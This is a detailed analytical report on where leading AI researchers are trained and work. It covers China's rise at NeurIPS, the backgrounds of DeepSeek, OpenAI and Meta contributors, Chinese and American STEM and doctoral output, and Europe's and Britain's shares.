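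Research cuts are also too recent to explain the rise in retention up to 2025. Huxiu reports that America's medical and science funding agencies have frozen or ended more than 8,000 grants, many of them for medical research unrelated to AI. Cuts in AI funding would threaten university researchers more than company staff, and Sheehan and Zhuang's 87 researchers included almost equal numbers of professors and company employees. Yu Xie, a sociologist at Princeton, told CNN that Chinese universities see the American changes as "a gift from Trump" that will help them recruit, but it will take several years of hiring to show whether they are right.

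Purdue University, in Indiana, is a clearer case of students losing their places directly because of political pressure. The Economist reports that in 2025 Purdue withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. The Economist does not report how many planned to study AI, or whether they then stayed in China or went to another university abroad. If other universities quietly admitted fewer Chinese applicants for the same reason, the total effect would be larger but much harder to detect.

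### China recruits few foreigners

So far China has succeeded mainly in keeping or bringing back people who earned their first degree there. In Carnegie China's sample, people with a first degree from another country make up only about 3% of authors working in China, compared with about two-thirds in America. Doubling their number in China would raise the country's share of the conference's authors by about one percentage point.

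In October 2026, Zeyi Yang reported in The New York Times that China had made recruiting the world's best scientists a national priority. Over the previous two years, it had introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants. The new K visa is for young people in science and technology, and Huxiu reports that applicants do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer. IANS described the results so far as limited.

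China was struggling to attract top non-Chinese talent before these measures, as MERICS found in 2024. The K visa began in October 2025, after NeurIPS had chosen its papers for that year, so the 2025 conference cannot show whether the visa works.

There is little other evidence. The Star's *Top Scientists Are Choosing China* reports that no official database records foreign or returning scientists who move to China. It found at least 20 prominent experts who had moved there in a year, based on announcements by universities and the scientists themselves. That count covers all sciences and includes returnees. Official incentives have usually been aimed at eminent people such as the chemist Charles Lieber, formerly of Harvard, who now works in Shenzhen. Younger foreigners also come, such as Mejed Jebali, a Tunisian doctoral student in AI at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who told The Star that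 he was impressed by the scale of the research and how quickly things get built.

Many of the advantages that bring Chinese researchers home do not apply to foreigners. The returnees The Economist interviewed wanted to be near their families, and Sheehan and Zhuang mention the chance to do leading research without working in a second language. A foreign researcher who moves to China usually has to leave family behind and learn Chinese.

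## Who works at the leading AI companies

Some people who build frontier models rarely or never publish at conferences, so conference studies can easily miss them, especially at American laboratories, because of their secrecy. But when a company releases a model, it often names the people who worked on it. Looking up those people is a useful check on the conference studies because the lists include engineers who may never have submitted a paper to NeurIPS. Each company decides whom to credit, so a list may not match its full staff. The available evidence covers DeepSeek in China, and OpenAI and Meta in America.

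### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

DeepSeek, founded in 2023, became famous in January 2025 when it released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks. It describes its models in papers with very long author lists. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 people listed as authors on five of these papers. Stanford HAI and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, collaborated on the study. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) summarises the same data, so it is not a second source of evidence. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution (2026) updated the study with the papers on two newer models, V3.2 and V4.

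Zegart and Johnston traced careers with OpenAlex, the open publication database that the AI Index also uses. They wrote programs to collect each author's publications, citations and institutions, then ordered the institutions by date. In 2025 they found profiles for 211 of the 223 authors and institutions for 201.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
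| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The update's main finding is that more than half of the authors with known affiliations have never had one outside China. But it lacks affiliations for 85 authors, or 24% of the total, compared with 10% in the first study. With those authors included, the share would be between 41%, if all 85 have had an affiliation outside China, and 65%, if none have. The higher end is more plausible. In 2025 the authors without a known institution had published very little, which suggests they were young, and young staff at a Chinese company have probably studied in China.

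Both studies call these authors researchers, but not all of them are. Of the 197 people credited on the paper for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance.

The Hoover Institution also reports that 70.3% of the internationally mobile contributors ended up in China, and concludes that America trains researchers who then leave. This figure can't show how often Chinese researchers return, because everyone in the sample worked on a Chinese company's models. Someone who left Tsinghua for a doctorate in California and then joined Google would almost certainly not be in the sample. The Economist's return rate of 28% and Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up are much better evidence of how often researchers return. The update also found that people who had spent longer in America were no less likely to return, but only 13 had been there for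 five years or more.

The 70.3% figure is surprisingly low for a group of DeepSeek authors, since it apparently means that nearly a third of the mobile contributors had their latest recorded affiliation outside China. Some may be former employees or outside collaborators, but the database probably lists the wrong affiliation for others.

Zegart and Johnston used citations to challenge the popular story that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced staff. They collected their first data in February 2025, weeks after R1 appeared, so the median of 249 citations mostly reflects earlier work. The later median of 681 is weaker evidence of experience because, according to the update, part of the increase came from the attention that DeepSeek's own 2025 papers received.

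The first study also compared DeepSeek's contributors with the 265 authors credited on OpenAI's o1. Using both full lists, OpenAI has the higher median citation count, 338 to 249, while DeepSeek is slightly ahead on the median h-index (the largest number *h* for which a person has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each), 7 to 6. The two groups therefore look roughly similar in experience, if the database has matched the right papers to the right people. The study highlighted a higher median of 501 citations for the 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers, but that figure compares DeepSeek's most regular contributors with OpenAI's entire list.

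### Why the accounts of DeepSeek's core staff differ

The Economist reported that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 held a degree from outside China. The Hoover Institution's update found that only ten of the 31 members of DeepSeek's "Key Team" had exclusively Chinese affiliations. Both findings can be true because they concern different groups and different kinds of foreign experience.

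DeepSeek named 18 people as core contributors to R1. Only eight of them are in the 2025 Key Team, which Zegart and Johnston defined as everyone who appeared on all the papers they studied. An affiliation is also much easier to acquire than a degree, since a research visit, internship or job can create one. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with American affiliations had spent just one year in the United States.

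The difference remains even for people in both groups. Ryan Allen, a researcher in international education, searched personal websites and professional profiles to find where R1's core contributors were educated. The table compares his results, published in College Towns as *Where Did the DeepSeek Team Go to University?*, with Zegart and Johnston's data. It covers the six people in both groups whom Zegart and Johnston linked to foreign institutions.

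| R1 core contributor | Foreign affiliations in Zegart and Johnston's data | Education that Allen found |
|---|---|---|
| Daya Guo | Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute; Microsoft Research in Britain | Sun Yat-sen University, including a doctorate run jointly with Microsoft Research Asia |
| Peiyi Wang | Boston College | Tianjin University; doctorate from Peking University |
| Qihao Zhu | Carnegie Mellon University; an institution in Singapore | Doctorate from Peking University |
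| Zhihong Shao | University of Michigan | Beihang University; doctorate from Tsinghua |
| Junxiao Song | An institution in South Korea | Zhejiang University; doctorate from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| Dejian Yang | Pharmaron in Britain; University of Technology Sydney | No degree found; affiliated with Beihang University |

Some of the foreign affiliations may reflect real visits. A student at Tsinghua could spend a few months in Michigan and still hold only Chinese degrees, in which case both accounts would be correct.

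Others look like mistakes. Zegart and Johnston list Peiyi Wang among those who moved to America and stayed, although Wang worked on all five DeepSeek papers. They list Zhenda Xie, another member of the Key Team, as having spent eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, an American optics society. Allen found that Xie had studied only in China and had interned at Microsoft Research Asia. The database may well have combined the DeepSeek engineer with a physicist of the same name. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, earned both his degrees at Zhejiang University, but the data show him moving back and forth between China and America.

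The list of American institutions in the 2025 study suggests the same. It includes a children's hospital, a charity for infants and their parents, and the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen. It also includes Creative Commons, which provides copyright licences, and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Both names often appear in the small print of scientific papers, where software could mistake them for an author's employer.

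In 2025, 14 of the 28 Key Team members with known affiliations had only Chinese ones; in the update, ten of 31 did. Anyone on all seven papers must also have been on the first five, so under unchanged rules the team would be the same 31 people. It is unlikely that several of them took posts abroad while helping to build DeepSeek's next two models. Changes in OpenAlex, or the update's stricter rules for including authors, are a better explanation.

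Errors of this kind mostly make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, because a single wrong foreign entry removes someone from the "only Chinese" group. But a person who took a master's degree abroad without publishing there would wrongly appear never to have left China. Most of the visible mistakes are wrong foreign entries, so the true share of DeepSeek authors who trained and worked only in China is probably higher than 53.5%.

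Allen's findings support The Economist's claim, with some reservations. Allen found no education records for six of the 18 core contributors, and The Economist did not explain how it traced them. Song's doctorate is from Hong Kong, so "none" holds only if Hong Kong counts as part of China. In *DeepSeek and AI Innovation*, Allen (2025) extended the search to 31 people, including some who had left the company and some who worked on other DeepSeek papers. He found education records for 22 of them. Two had foreign doctorates, from Monash University in Australia and the University of Texas at Austin, and both had worked on a model for interpreting images.

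Liang had described the company similarly. Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war* quotes him as saying that the team behind V2, an earlier model, included no one who had returned from overseas and consisted largely of recent graduates and doctoral students from top universities. He had an interest in promoting that image, but the degrees fit it fairly well. Peking University alone awarded nine of the 23 graduate degrees Allen counted.

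### OpenAI's contributors to GPT-5

The Economist looked up 483 people credited on GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Of these, 15%, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. By comparison, about 35% of America-based authors at NeurIPS 2025 had a Chinese first degree.

Part of the gap exists because OpenAI also credits people who do no research. The Economist noted that OpenAI's 483 people included marketing, design and leadership staff. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes an earlier model, credits seven people for legal work and many others for writing the blog post that announced the model. Removing everyone under such headings would also remove researchers such as John Schulman, who is listed under both leadership and the blog post.

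If a third of the people credited on GPT-5 were not researchers, and none of them had studied in China, the share among researchers would be about 22%. To reach 35%, well over half of the list would have to be non-research staff without Chinese degrees. OpenAI therefore probably employs a smaller proportion of Chinese-trained researchers than the American institutions that publish at NeurIPS, many of which are universities with large numbers of Chinese doctoral students. This conclusion is tentative because The Economist did not report how many people's education it could not determine. If it counted those people as having no Chinese degree, the real share is higher.

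The 15% also differs from the conference studies' figures on origin because it includes people who earned a first degree elsewhere and a later one in China.

### Meta's superintelligence laboratory

The share from China is much larger at Meta, but the best-known figure comes from a poor source. In 2025 a user of the social network X published what was supposedly a list of 44 people in the company's new Superintelligence Labs. Sohail writes in *Meta's Superintelligence Team Currently Comprises Of 44 Employees* that the user got it from an anonymous employee. Half of the people on it were described as being from China, 70% as researchers and 40% as having come from OpenAI. NDTV was more careful and described them as "allegedly" working on the project.

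Neither account explains what "from China" means. It could refer to birth, nationality or education, and whoever compiled the list might have guessed from names. The list also shows only one moment in a hiring campaign. Some recruits left within weeks, and others never started in the roles Meta had announced.

Better evidence exists for a smaller group, the researchers Meta recruited for its laboratory. Metz and Tan (2025), in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, reported on a memo in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named 11 of them. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were born in China. *China Could Yet Trump the US in a Big Scramble for AI* counts degrees rather than birthplaces and includes Ruoming Pang, whom Meta later hired from Apple. It found that eight of 12 recruits had graduated from universities in mainland China.

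These figures make the leaked list's 50% believable, but the named recruits were exceptionally sought-after, and their backgrounds may differ from those of Meta's other AI staff. The list covers only 44 people. It is good evidence that Meta turned to Chinese-trained researchers when it wanted to build an elite team quickly, but it shows little about the whole company and even less about American laboratories in general.

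### Dependence on researchers trained in China

Researchers trained in China matter to laboratories in both countries, but DeepSeek depends far less on American training than Meta's new laboratory does on Chinese training. Most of the recruits Meta chose to announce have Chinese degrees, while none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 whose education Allen could trace has an American degree. A strong laboratory can therefore recruit nearly all its staff from Chinese universities.

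Data on DeepSeek alone are not enough to tell how common home-grown staff are at Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek deliberately hired local graduates, so its staff may be more home-grown than those of its Chinese rivals. No comparable study covers the staff of Alibaba or ByteDance, and Moonshot AI's founder has an American doctorate.

Researchers with Chinese degrees may still have learned the field with foreign help. Allen identified 13 academics and company scientists who had supervised or worked with DeepSeek's staff while those staff were students. Five had graduate degrees from abroad and eight had only Chinese degrees. Four of the 13 had worked for Microsoft's research arm. Metz and Tan report that Microsoft has co-written at least 92 important papers with Chinese organisations since 2018, more than any other company.

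## China's science and engineering education as a source of researchers

Nearly all the DeepSeek staff whose education Allen could trace had studied only in China. The Economist counted Chinese education among the country's advantages. It reported that around two-fifths of Chinese university students take STEM subjects, roughly double America's share, and argued that a large pool of people who understand AI makes breakthroughs more likely. Both shares are correct under one common definition of STEM, but they are a poor guide to the number of AI researchers because very few STEM graduates go on to do AI research.

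### Where the two-fifths figure comes from

The Economist did not name its source, but its figures match *The Global Distribution of STEM Graduates*, by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET found that over 40% of 2020 graduates in China had taken STEM subjects, compared with 20% in the United States. It used national statistics and UNESCO and OECD definitions, under which STEM covers natural sciences, mathematics, statistics, computing, engineering, manufacturing and construction. IndustryWeek's *The Countries With The Most STEM Graduates* gives China's share in 2013 as 40%, also more than twice America's.

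If The Economist did rely on CSET, it used figures almost six years old that describe graduates, not current students. The distinction matters in America, where students often change subject. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* follows pupils who were in ninth grade in 2009. Of those who went on to college, 38% first chose a STEM major, broadly defined. Only 55% of that group had completed a STEM qualification by 2021, although other students had switched into STEM.

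The choice of which subjects count as science matters more. America's National Science Foundation also includes social sciences and psychology. Under this definition, about 40% of first degrees in most major countries are in science and engineering. Winters's *What Counts as STEM Education?* includes the United States among these countries. China's apparent lead in the share of degrees that are in STEM then largely disappears, but its graduates still include far more engineers.

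Chinese statistics raise a similar problem because they use broad categories. The Guangzhou Statistics Bureau's *普通高等院校各类专业本科学生数 (2023年)* lists the city's bachelor's students by subject. Science and engineering account for 34% of them, or 42% with agriculture and medicine included. Guangzhou may not be typical of China, but its figures show that "two-fifths" can depend on whether agriculture and medicine are counted.

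China's graduate totals also include many technicians. According to the Chinese Ministry of Education's *2020-2021学年初全国各级各类学历教育学生情况* (2021), about 8.70 million people completed regular higher education in 2020. Of these, 3.77 million, or 43%, had taken short courses, which usually last two or three years. CSET treats both countries alike by counting these courses alongside American associate degrees, but neither qualification normally leads to research.

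*China's Approach to Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2020) already described most of these difficulties, and the newer, larger statistics are no easier to compare. Chinese officials often defined engineering very broadly and grouped technician courses with bachelor's degrees. Quality also varied widely. Several top universities had many staff doing advanced research, while weaker ones struggled to find qualified teachers.

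### Separating population from subject choice

The number of STEM graduates depends on a country's population, its graduates per head and the share of graduates who took STEM subjects. The table combines CSET's shares with the Chinese ministry's total. American institutions awarded about 4.1 million degrees in 2020, from associate degrees to doctorates.

| 2020 | China | United States | China relative to the United States |
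|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.41 billion | 331 million | 4.3 times |
| Graduates per 1,000 people | 6.2 | 12.4 | 0.5 times |
| STEM share | 40% | 20% | 2 times |
| STEM graduates | 3.5 million | 0.82 million | 4.2 times |

China and America each produced about 2,500 STEM graduates per million people, so China's fourfold lead in STEM graduates matched its lead in population. China had fewer graduates per head, but a larger share of them took STEM subjects, which made up the difference. If only 20% of Chinese graduates had taken STEM subjects, China would still have had about twice as many STEM graduates as America.

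The calculation is approximate. The American total counts degrees, so someone who earns two in a year appears twice, and the Chinese total leaves out about 2.5 million graduates of adult higher education. If the same share of them studied STEM, including them would raise China's lead to about 5.5 times.

China has expanded its universities since then. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* gives a projection of 12.22 million graduates for 2025. If America still awards about as many degrees as it did then, and neither country's STEM share has changed, China now produces about six times as many STEM graduates as America. More young Chinese people now go to university, so their choice of subject does more than make up for a low graduation rate.

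The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, writes that China's college attendance rate now matches America's. With four times the population, an equal attendance rate and double the STEM share, China would have an eightfold lead, close to the "more than eight to one" in Semafor's *Chinese universities rise in global rankings* (2026). But attendance rates describe people who are still studying, and a rise in attendance takes several years to increase the number of graduates.

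Further growth will be harder. China's higher-education enrolment rate reached 61.3% in 2025, according to the education ministry's annual bulletin, *2025 年全国教育事业发展统计公报* (2026). The target in the national five-year plan is 65% (reprinted by Hangzhou Normal University, 2026). But 18.6 million children finished primary school in 2025 and only 14.6 million started it, according to the same bulletin. The pool of university applicants will therefore shrink by about a fifth between the early and late 2030s. To keep student numbers level, the enrolment rate would have to rise from 65% to more than 80%.

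### From school to a first conference paper

Only a small fraction of China's science and engineering graduates become AI researchers. Combining the two analyses of NeurIPS 2025 gives about 14,000 authors of Chinese origin. China awards nearly 2 million first degrees in science and engineering a year, according to *America's Innovation Future at Risk Without STEM Growth* (2025) by the American technology think tank ITIF. Even if all 14,000 authors had graduated in the past decade, they would be fewer than one in a thousand of that decade's graduates. The number of AI researchers could therefore grow substantially with no change in the number of STEM graduates, and training another million technicians could leave it almost unchanged.

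A national examination largely determines which university a Chinese student can attend, and Semafor reports that a separate "genius program" recruits 100,000 talented teenagers a year and often speeds up their education. In 2017 the government chose 42 leading universities for extra money and recruitment privileges. The State Council's education plan for 2026 to 2030 would add at least 100,000 undergraduate places at the elite institutions in the wider group this programme covers. Students in those places are more likely to become researchers than students in technician training, provided the universities can find enough good teachers.

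Universities have also created degrees in AI. Nanjing University opened a school of AI in 2018, and a year later the education ministry approved the first 35 undergraduate majors called "artificial intelligence". By 2020, 196 universities reportedly had new AI-related efforts, but Zwetsloot could not tell how many were making new investments rather than embellishing existing courses.

The label has since spread well beyond computer science. The Ministry of Education's 2024 list of newly approved majors, *2024年度普通高等学校本科专业备案和审批结果*, includes AI education at Beijing Normal University and an arts degree in intelligent imaging at the Communication University of China. The government also closes courses it considers outdated. *Chinese universities add 29 new undergraduate majors* (Zou, 2025) reports that universities added 1,839 programmes in that round, suspended admissions to 2,220 and phased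 out 1,428. The number of AI majors is therefore a better measure of how quickly universities respond to official priorities than of how many researchers they train.

The new degrees also came too late to explain much of China's rise. A student who entered one of the first 35 majors in 2019 would have graduated in 2023 and been in the second year of a graduate course when NeurIPS 2025 papers were due. A few such students may be among the authors, but most of the other authors studied subjects such as computer science, automation, electronics or mathematics.

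Students usually write their first conference paper during a master's degree or doctorate, when they join a supervisor's group and can use its computers and work with experienced co-authors. Graduate places are therefore a closer measure of research training than undergraduate places. China admitted 1.11 million postgraduates in 2020 and about 1.3 million in 2023. *Top schools report more grads than undergrads* (Zhao, 2024) found that postgraduates now outnumber undergraduates at leading universities.

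Only part of this growth is in research training. Chinese postgraduates take either academic degrees or professional ones, which prepare them for practical work in fields such as engineering, law and business. According to Xinhua's *56.4% of China's postgraduates hold professional degrees* (2023), the professional share was 56.4% in 2022, up from 32.3% in 2012. The national plan calls for more professional degrees, and for more engineers among master's and doctoral students. Some students on professional degrees publish, especially in engineering, but the number of postgraduates has probably grown faster than the number learning to do research.

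### Doctorates in China and America

China awarded 53,385 doctorates in science and engineering in 2022 and the United States awarded 44,739, according to *International Comparisons and Global Competitiveness* by NCSES, the American government's centre for science statistics. China overtook the United States in 2019. Its 19% lead is small for a country with four times as many people, but it understates China's strength in the subjects closest to AI. The American total includes about 10,000 doctorates in social and behavioural sciences and the Chinese total only about 2,400, based on the shares NCSES gives for each field. Without them, China's lead is nearly 50%.

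China awarded about 30,000 doctorates in engineering and computing in 2022, about twice the 15,000 or so that the United States awarded in 2023. Chinese statistics do not separate computing from the rest of engineering, so the number of Chinese doctorates in computing, the field closest to AI, is unknown.

Students on temporary visas received 38% of America's science and engineering doctorates overall in 2024, 54% of those in engineering and 61% of those in computing, according to the National Science Board. At these rates, about 7,000 of the 15,000 engineering and computing doctorates went to citizens and permanent residents.

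China is the largest source of foreign doctoral students in science and engineering in America, with about 38,000 enrolled in 2025. The number of foreign doctoral students in these fields barely changed between 2024 and 2025, while foreign master's enrolment fell by 24%, mainly because fewer Indians enrolled. Most of the Chinese students stay in America after earning their doctorates.

China's annual output of doctorates has probably risen since 2022. *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* (Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues, 2021) forecast that China would produce more than 77,000 STEM doctorates a year by 2025, against about 40,000 in the United States. It put China ahead since the mid-2000s, so its definition must differ from that of NCSES, and the 2022 figure cannot be used to check the forecast.

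Admissions data provide a rough check on the 77,000 figure. China admitted 116,047 doctoral students in all subjects in 2020, and about 65% of its doctorates are in science and engineering. If all these students finished, about 75,000 would earn doctorates in those fields, mostly in 2024 and 2025. Some will drop out or take longer, so 77,000 looks slightly too high under the NCSES definition. In their October 2024 policy on doctoral education, the Communist Party and State Council called for more doctoral students, but also for universities to remove more of those who perform poorly.

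### What the White House economists found

The White House Council of Economic Advisers' January 2025 *AI Talent Report* classed 154 of the 2,320 fields in American education statistics as relevant to AI software or hardware. Between 2010 and 2022 the number of American bachelor's degrees in these fields more than doubled, while master's degrees rose by 71% and doctorates by 48%. Only 205 of the 2022 doctorates were in a field called artificial intelligence, so counting only degrees with "AI" in the title would miss most of the people able to do the work.

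The economists could not do the same for China because its statistics use only broad categories such as "science". They instead compared all science and engineering degrees except those in agriculture and medicine. In 2022 China awarded nearly six times as many of these bachelor's degrees as America. It also awarded 99% more doctorates, up from 65% more in 2018. The doctoral lead was closer to 50% on a second set of American data.

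The report's summary calls these degrees "AI-relevant", although about a third of the American ones are in other fields and the proportion for China is unknown. China would still lead in relevant bachelor's degrees unless only about one in nine of its science and engineering graduates had studied a relevant field, compared with two in three in America. Its doctoral lead would disappear if about one in three of its doctorates were relevant, or about 45% on the second set of American data. Those proportions would be low for a country with so many engineers, but they are possible.

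### Whether more STEM graduates mean more leading researchers

The number of graduates does not explain China's rise at NeurIPS, because China's lead over the United States in graduates did not grow as its lead in authors did. ITIF reports 1.39 million Chinese first degrees in science and engineering in 2011 and 653,341 American ones, a ratio of 2.1 to 1. By 2020 there were nearly 2 million Chinese degrees and just under 900,000 American ones, so the ratio had hardly changed. Between the 2019 and 2025 conferences, however, the ratio of Chinese-origin to American-origin authors rose from about 1.5 to more than 4.

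Part of this could be a delayed effect of university expansion. China awarded only 360,000 such degrees in 2000, so older authors graduated when its universities were much smaller, and they are gradually retiring. The mix of subjects may also have shifted faster towards computing in China. Even so, authors' origins changed far more than the supply of graduates did. The expansion probably made the rise possible, but other changes must have turned more of those graduates into AI researchers. These could include students moving into AI from other technical subjects, better-funded laboratories and stronger pressure to publish.

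South Korea and India provide another test. The table compares the number of doctorates with The Economist's count of first authors by place of work. The figures for engineering and computing are approximate, and India's doctorate figures are from 2021.

| | Science and engineering doctorates, 2022 | Of which engineering and computing | First authors at NeurIPS 2025 | First authors per 1,000 engineering and computing doctorates |
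|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 53,385 | 30,000 | 2,152 | about 70 |
| United States | 44,739 | 15,000 | 1,810 | about 120 |
| South Korea | 8,571 | 4,900 | 244 | about 50 |
| India | 22,515 | 7,200 | 28 | about 4 |

India has more bachelor's graduates in science and engineering than America, and CSET puts India's STEM share above 30%. India also awards more than twice as many science and engineering doctorates as South Korea, yet it had about a ninth as many first authors. Emigration explains some of the difference, since about four-fifths of the Indian-origin authors in the 2022 sample worked abroad. But even with five times as many first authors, India would have only 140, fewer than South Korea had.

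A large number of STEM students is therefore not enough to produce a lot of research. South Korea spends about 5% of its national income on research and development and India less than 1%, so Korean graduates have many more laboratories to work in. China spends 2.7% and the United States 3.4%. A comparison of four countries cannot prove that research spending makes the difference, and Indian and Korean universities differ in many other ways. But it is consistent with the view that China's large student body led to research because the country also built places to do it.

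America still has more first authors per engineering or computing doctorate than China. The White House economists found a similar gap in older data, which showed that America produced 90% more top AI researchers with doctorates, although China awarded nearly twice as many science and engineering doctorates. The economists thought American graduates might be better equipped for the most skilled AI work. American universities may also have picked better students, many of them from China. If more of those Chinese students now take their doctorates in Beijing or Shanghai, the gap should narrow even if teaching doesn't change in either country.

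### Graduates who cannot find suitable work

China's labour market is the main reason to doubt that ever more graduates will help. Zwetsloot cites an extensive study of the 1.34 million undergraduate engineers China said it produced in 2006, which found that only about a quarter went into jobs or further study suitable for someone with a good bachelor's degree. The finding is two decades old, but complaints about a mismatch between degrees and jobs have continued. Brookings notes that official urban youth unemployment exceeded 20% in 2023, before the government changed how it calculates the rate.

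That rate covers young people of every education level, so it does not show how many STEM graduates are out of work. It is also compatible with a shortage of AI specialists. The returnees The Economist interviewed gave the strong job market as a reason for going back to China, and headhunters would not offer Silicon Valley pay if ordinary engineering graduates could do the same work.

Weak demand for ordinary graduates can increase the number of postgraduates, because a master's degree delays the job search and may improve the chances of finding work. Some of those students will become good researchers, while others will leave research after the one paper their course requires.

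## Britain's and Europe's share of AI researchers

The Economist compared China's researchers with those of America, Britain and Europe combined, but discussed America far more than the other two. Europe has far fewer leading researchers than China or America, and two of its best-known universities have dropped out of the top rankings. Even so, its AI workforce has grown, and China's gains at NeurIPS since 2022 have come almost entirely from America's share.

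### Europe's first authors at NeurIPS 2025

The figures below come from a repost of The Economist's chart of first authors by place of work. The chart's country figures add up to 5,763, about 60 fewer than the number of papers the conference accepted. "Europe" here means the EU, Britain, Switzerland and Norway.

| Place | First authors | Share of total | First authors per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
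| China | 2,152 | 37.3% | 1.5 |
| United States | 1,810 | 31.4% | 5.3 |
| Europe, including Britain | 911 | 15.8% | 1.7 |
| European Union | 550 | 9.5% | 1.2 |
| Britain | 230 | 4.0% | 3.3 |
| Germany | 210 | 3.6% | 2.5 |
| Switzerland | 129 | 2.2% | 14 |
| France | 103 | 1.8% | 1.5 |

Britain came fourth in the world, just behind South Korea with 244. Britain, Germany and Switzerland have about 30% of Europe's population but 62% of its first authors. Spain and Poland, with more than 80 million people between them, had 31 first authors, compared with 157 in Singapore, which has 6 million people.

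China had more than twice as many first authors as Europe, but fewer than the 2,721 from America and Europe combined. The claim that China has more researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined holds for Digital Science's count but not for The Economist's own count of this conference.

The EU's position also depends heavily on the source. In Digital Science's 2025 totals, the EU had twice as many active AI researchers as America, but at NeurIPS it had less than a third as many first authors. For every 100 researchers in those totals, America had about 18 first authors at the conference, China 7 and the EU 3. The totals are rounded, but not by enough to explain the sixfold difference between America and the EU. Many European researchers presumably publish mainly in journals, at smaller conferences or in applied fields.

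### When China passed Britain

When City AM reported that China "is overtaking the UK" in the race for AI talent, China had already been ahead for years.

At NeurIPS, China had passed Britain by 2022, when about 28% of authors worked in China and 42% in America. Britain would have needed nearly all of the remaining 30% to be ahead. Britain could have been ahead of China in 2016. It was probably not ahead in 2019, when 11% of authors worked in China, because it would have needed more than a third of all authors outside China and America. According to the Shanghai white paper that Yicai covered, China led the world in the total number of AI papers from 2018.

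City AM also extended two of The Economist's comparisons to include Britain. It wrote that China's share of STEM students was roughly double that of "Western countries, including the UK", where The Economist had mentioned only America. Jensen Huang's remark was about the United States falling behind, but City AM applied it to Western countries in general.

Britain and Europe do better relative to population. Based on the 2025 totals in Future Campus, the EU had about twice as many active AI researchers per head as China. Those totals have no figure for Britain. At NeurIPS, Britain had about twice as many first authors per head as China, while the EU had slightly fewer than China.

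### A smaller share of a larger total

Britain's share of the world's AI papers fell from 5.9% in 2015 to 4.6% in 2024, even though its output rose from 2,660 papers to 14,279. Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026) gives these figures, which come from Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier.

Dividing the number of British papers by Britain's share gives world totals of about 45,000 papers in 2015 and 310,000 in 2024. British output grew by about 20% a year and world output by about 24%, so Britain's share fell by more than a fifth over the nine years. To keep its 2015 share, Britain would have needed about 18,300 papers in 2024, 4,000 more than it published.

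The same is probably true of the EU. Hung (2025), in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025*, found that the EU and America together produced over 57% of AI publications in 2000 and less than 25% in 2025, while China's share rose from under 5% to nearly 36%. Hung divided the credit for each paper among its authors' countries and left Britain out of the EU in every year. Ellis gives world totals of just under 10,000 AI publications in 2000 and 60,000 in 2024. Applying Hung's percentages to these totals suggests that the combined output of the EU and America grew to about two and a half times its 2000 level while their share more than halved. This is a rough estimate because the two sources use different databases.

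Growth in the number of papers may mean only that each researcher is publishing more. But *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, reports that the EU's AI workforce doubled between 2016 and 2023. That workforce includes software and data staff as well as researchers.

Europe's share of NeurIPS authors may not have fallen recently. The Carnegie Endowment describes Europe as a slightly more attractive place for top researchers to work than in 2022. If that means its share rose slightly, the number of authors working in Europe more than doubled, because the number of accepted papers did.

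The figures for other countries also suggest that Europe's share did not fall the most. In Ma and Yang's series, the share of authors working outside China and America fell only from 26.5% to 25.2% between 2022 and 2025. In MacroPolo's and The Economist's figures, it was 30% in both 2019 and 2022 and 31% in 2025. Europe could still have lost share to South Korea and Singapore, which are in the same group, but it cannot have lost much to China.

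### Where European researchers go

In Carnegie China's study, only 60% of authors with a European first degree still worked in Europe, a lower retention rate than China's or America's. A region can have a low retention rate and still be a more attractive place to work, because people from elsewhere can replace those who leave.

ETH Zurich and the University of Oxford, which had been the top European institutions, dropped out of the study's ranking. They may still have more NeurIPS authors than before, because a university that doubles its number can fall in the ranking if Chinese and Singaporean universities grow faster. Europe's researchers are also spread over many medium-sized universities, which makes it harder for any one university to rank highly.

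Other studies disagree about whether Europe is gaining AI talent. Interface used online career profiles collected by the data firm Revelio Labs and found that, for the first time in years, more AI workers were moving from America to Europe than the other way. *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain*, by NSDPI, a research institute at the University of Virginia, traced researchers through their publications and found that Britain, France and Germany each train a very small and shrinking share of top AI researchers and lose more researchers than they gain.

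Both findings can be true, because Europe could gain people from America while losing more to other places, and because Interface counts many workers who never publish. Britain's balance is probably close to zero, since the AI Index's monthly figures add up to a net gain of about 60 people in 2025.

Interface also reported that European countries increasingly rely on people they educated themselves. Between April 2024 and September 2025, the share of AI workers with a domestic degree rose from 46% to 49.8% in Germany and from 50.2% to 59.1% in Finland. Interface attributed such gains to investment in AI education, but the Finnish share rose too fast for that. Even if every newcomer had studied in Finland, the workforce would have had to grow by 22% in 17 months to produce that rise. Part of it probably comes from a change in which profiles Revelio collected or in how software classified them.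 Interface's software classified 80 of 100 test profiles correctly.

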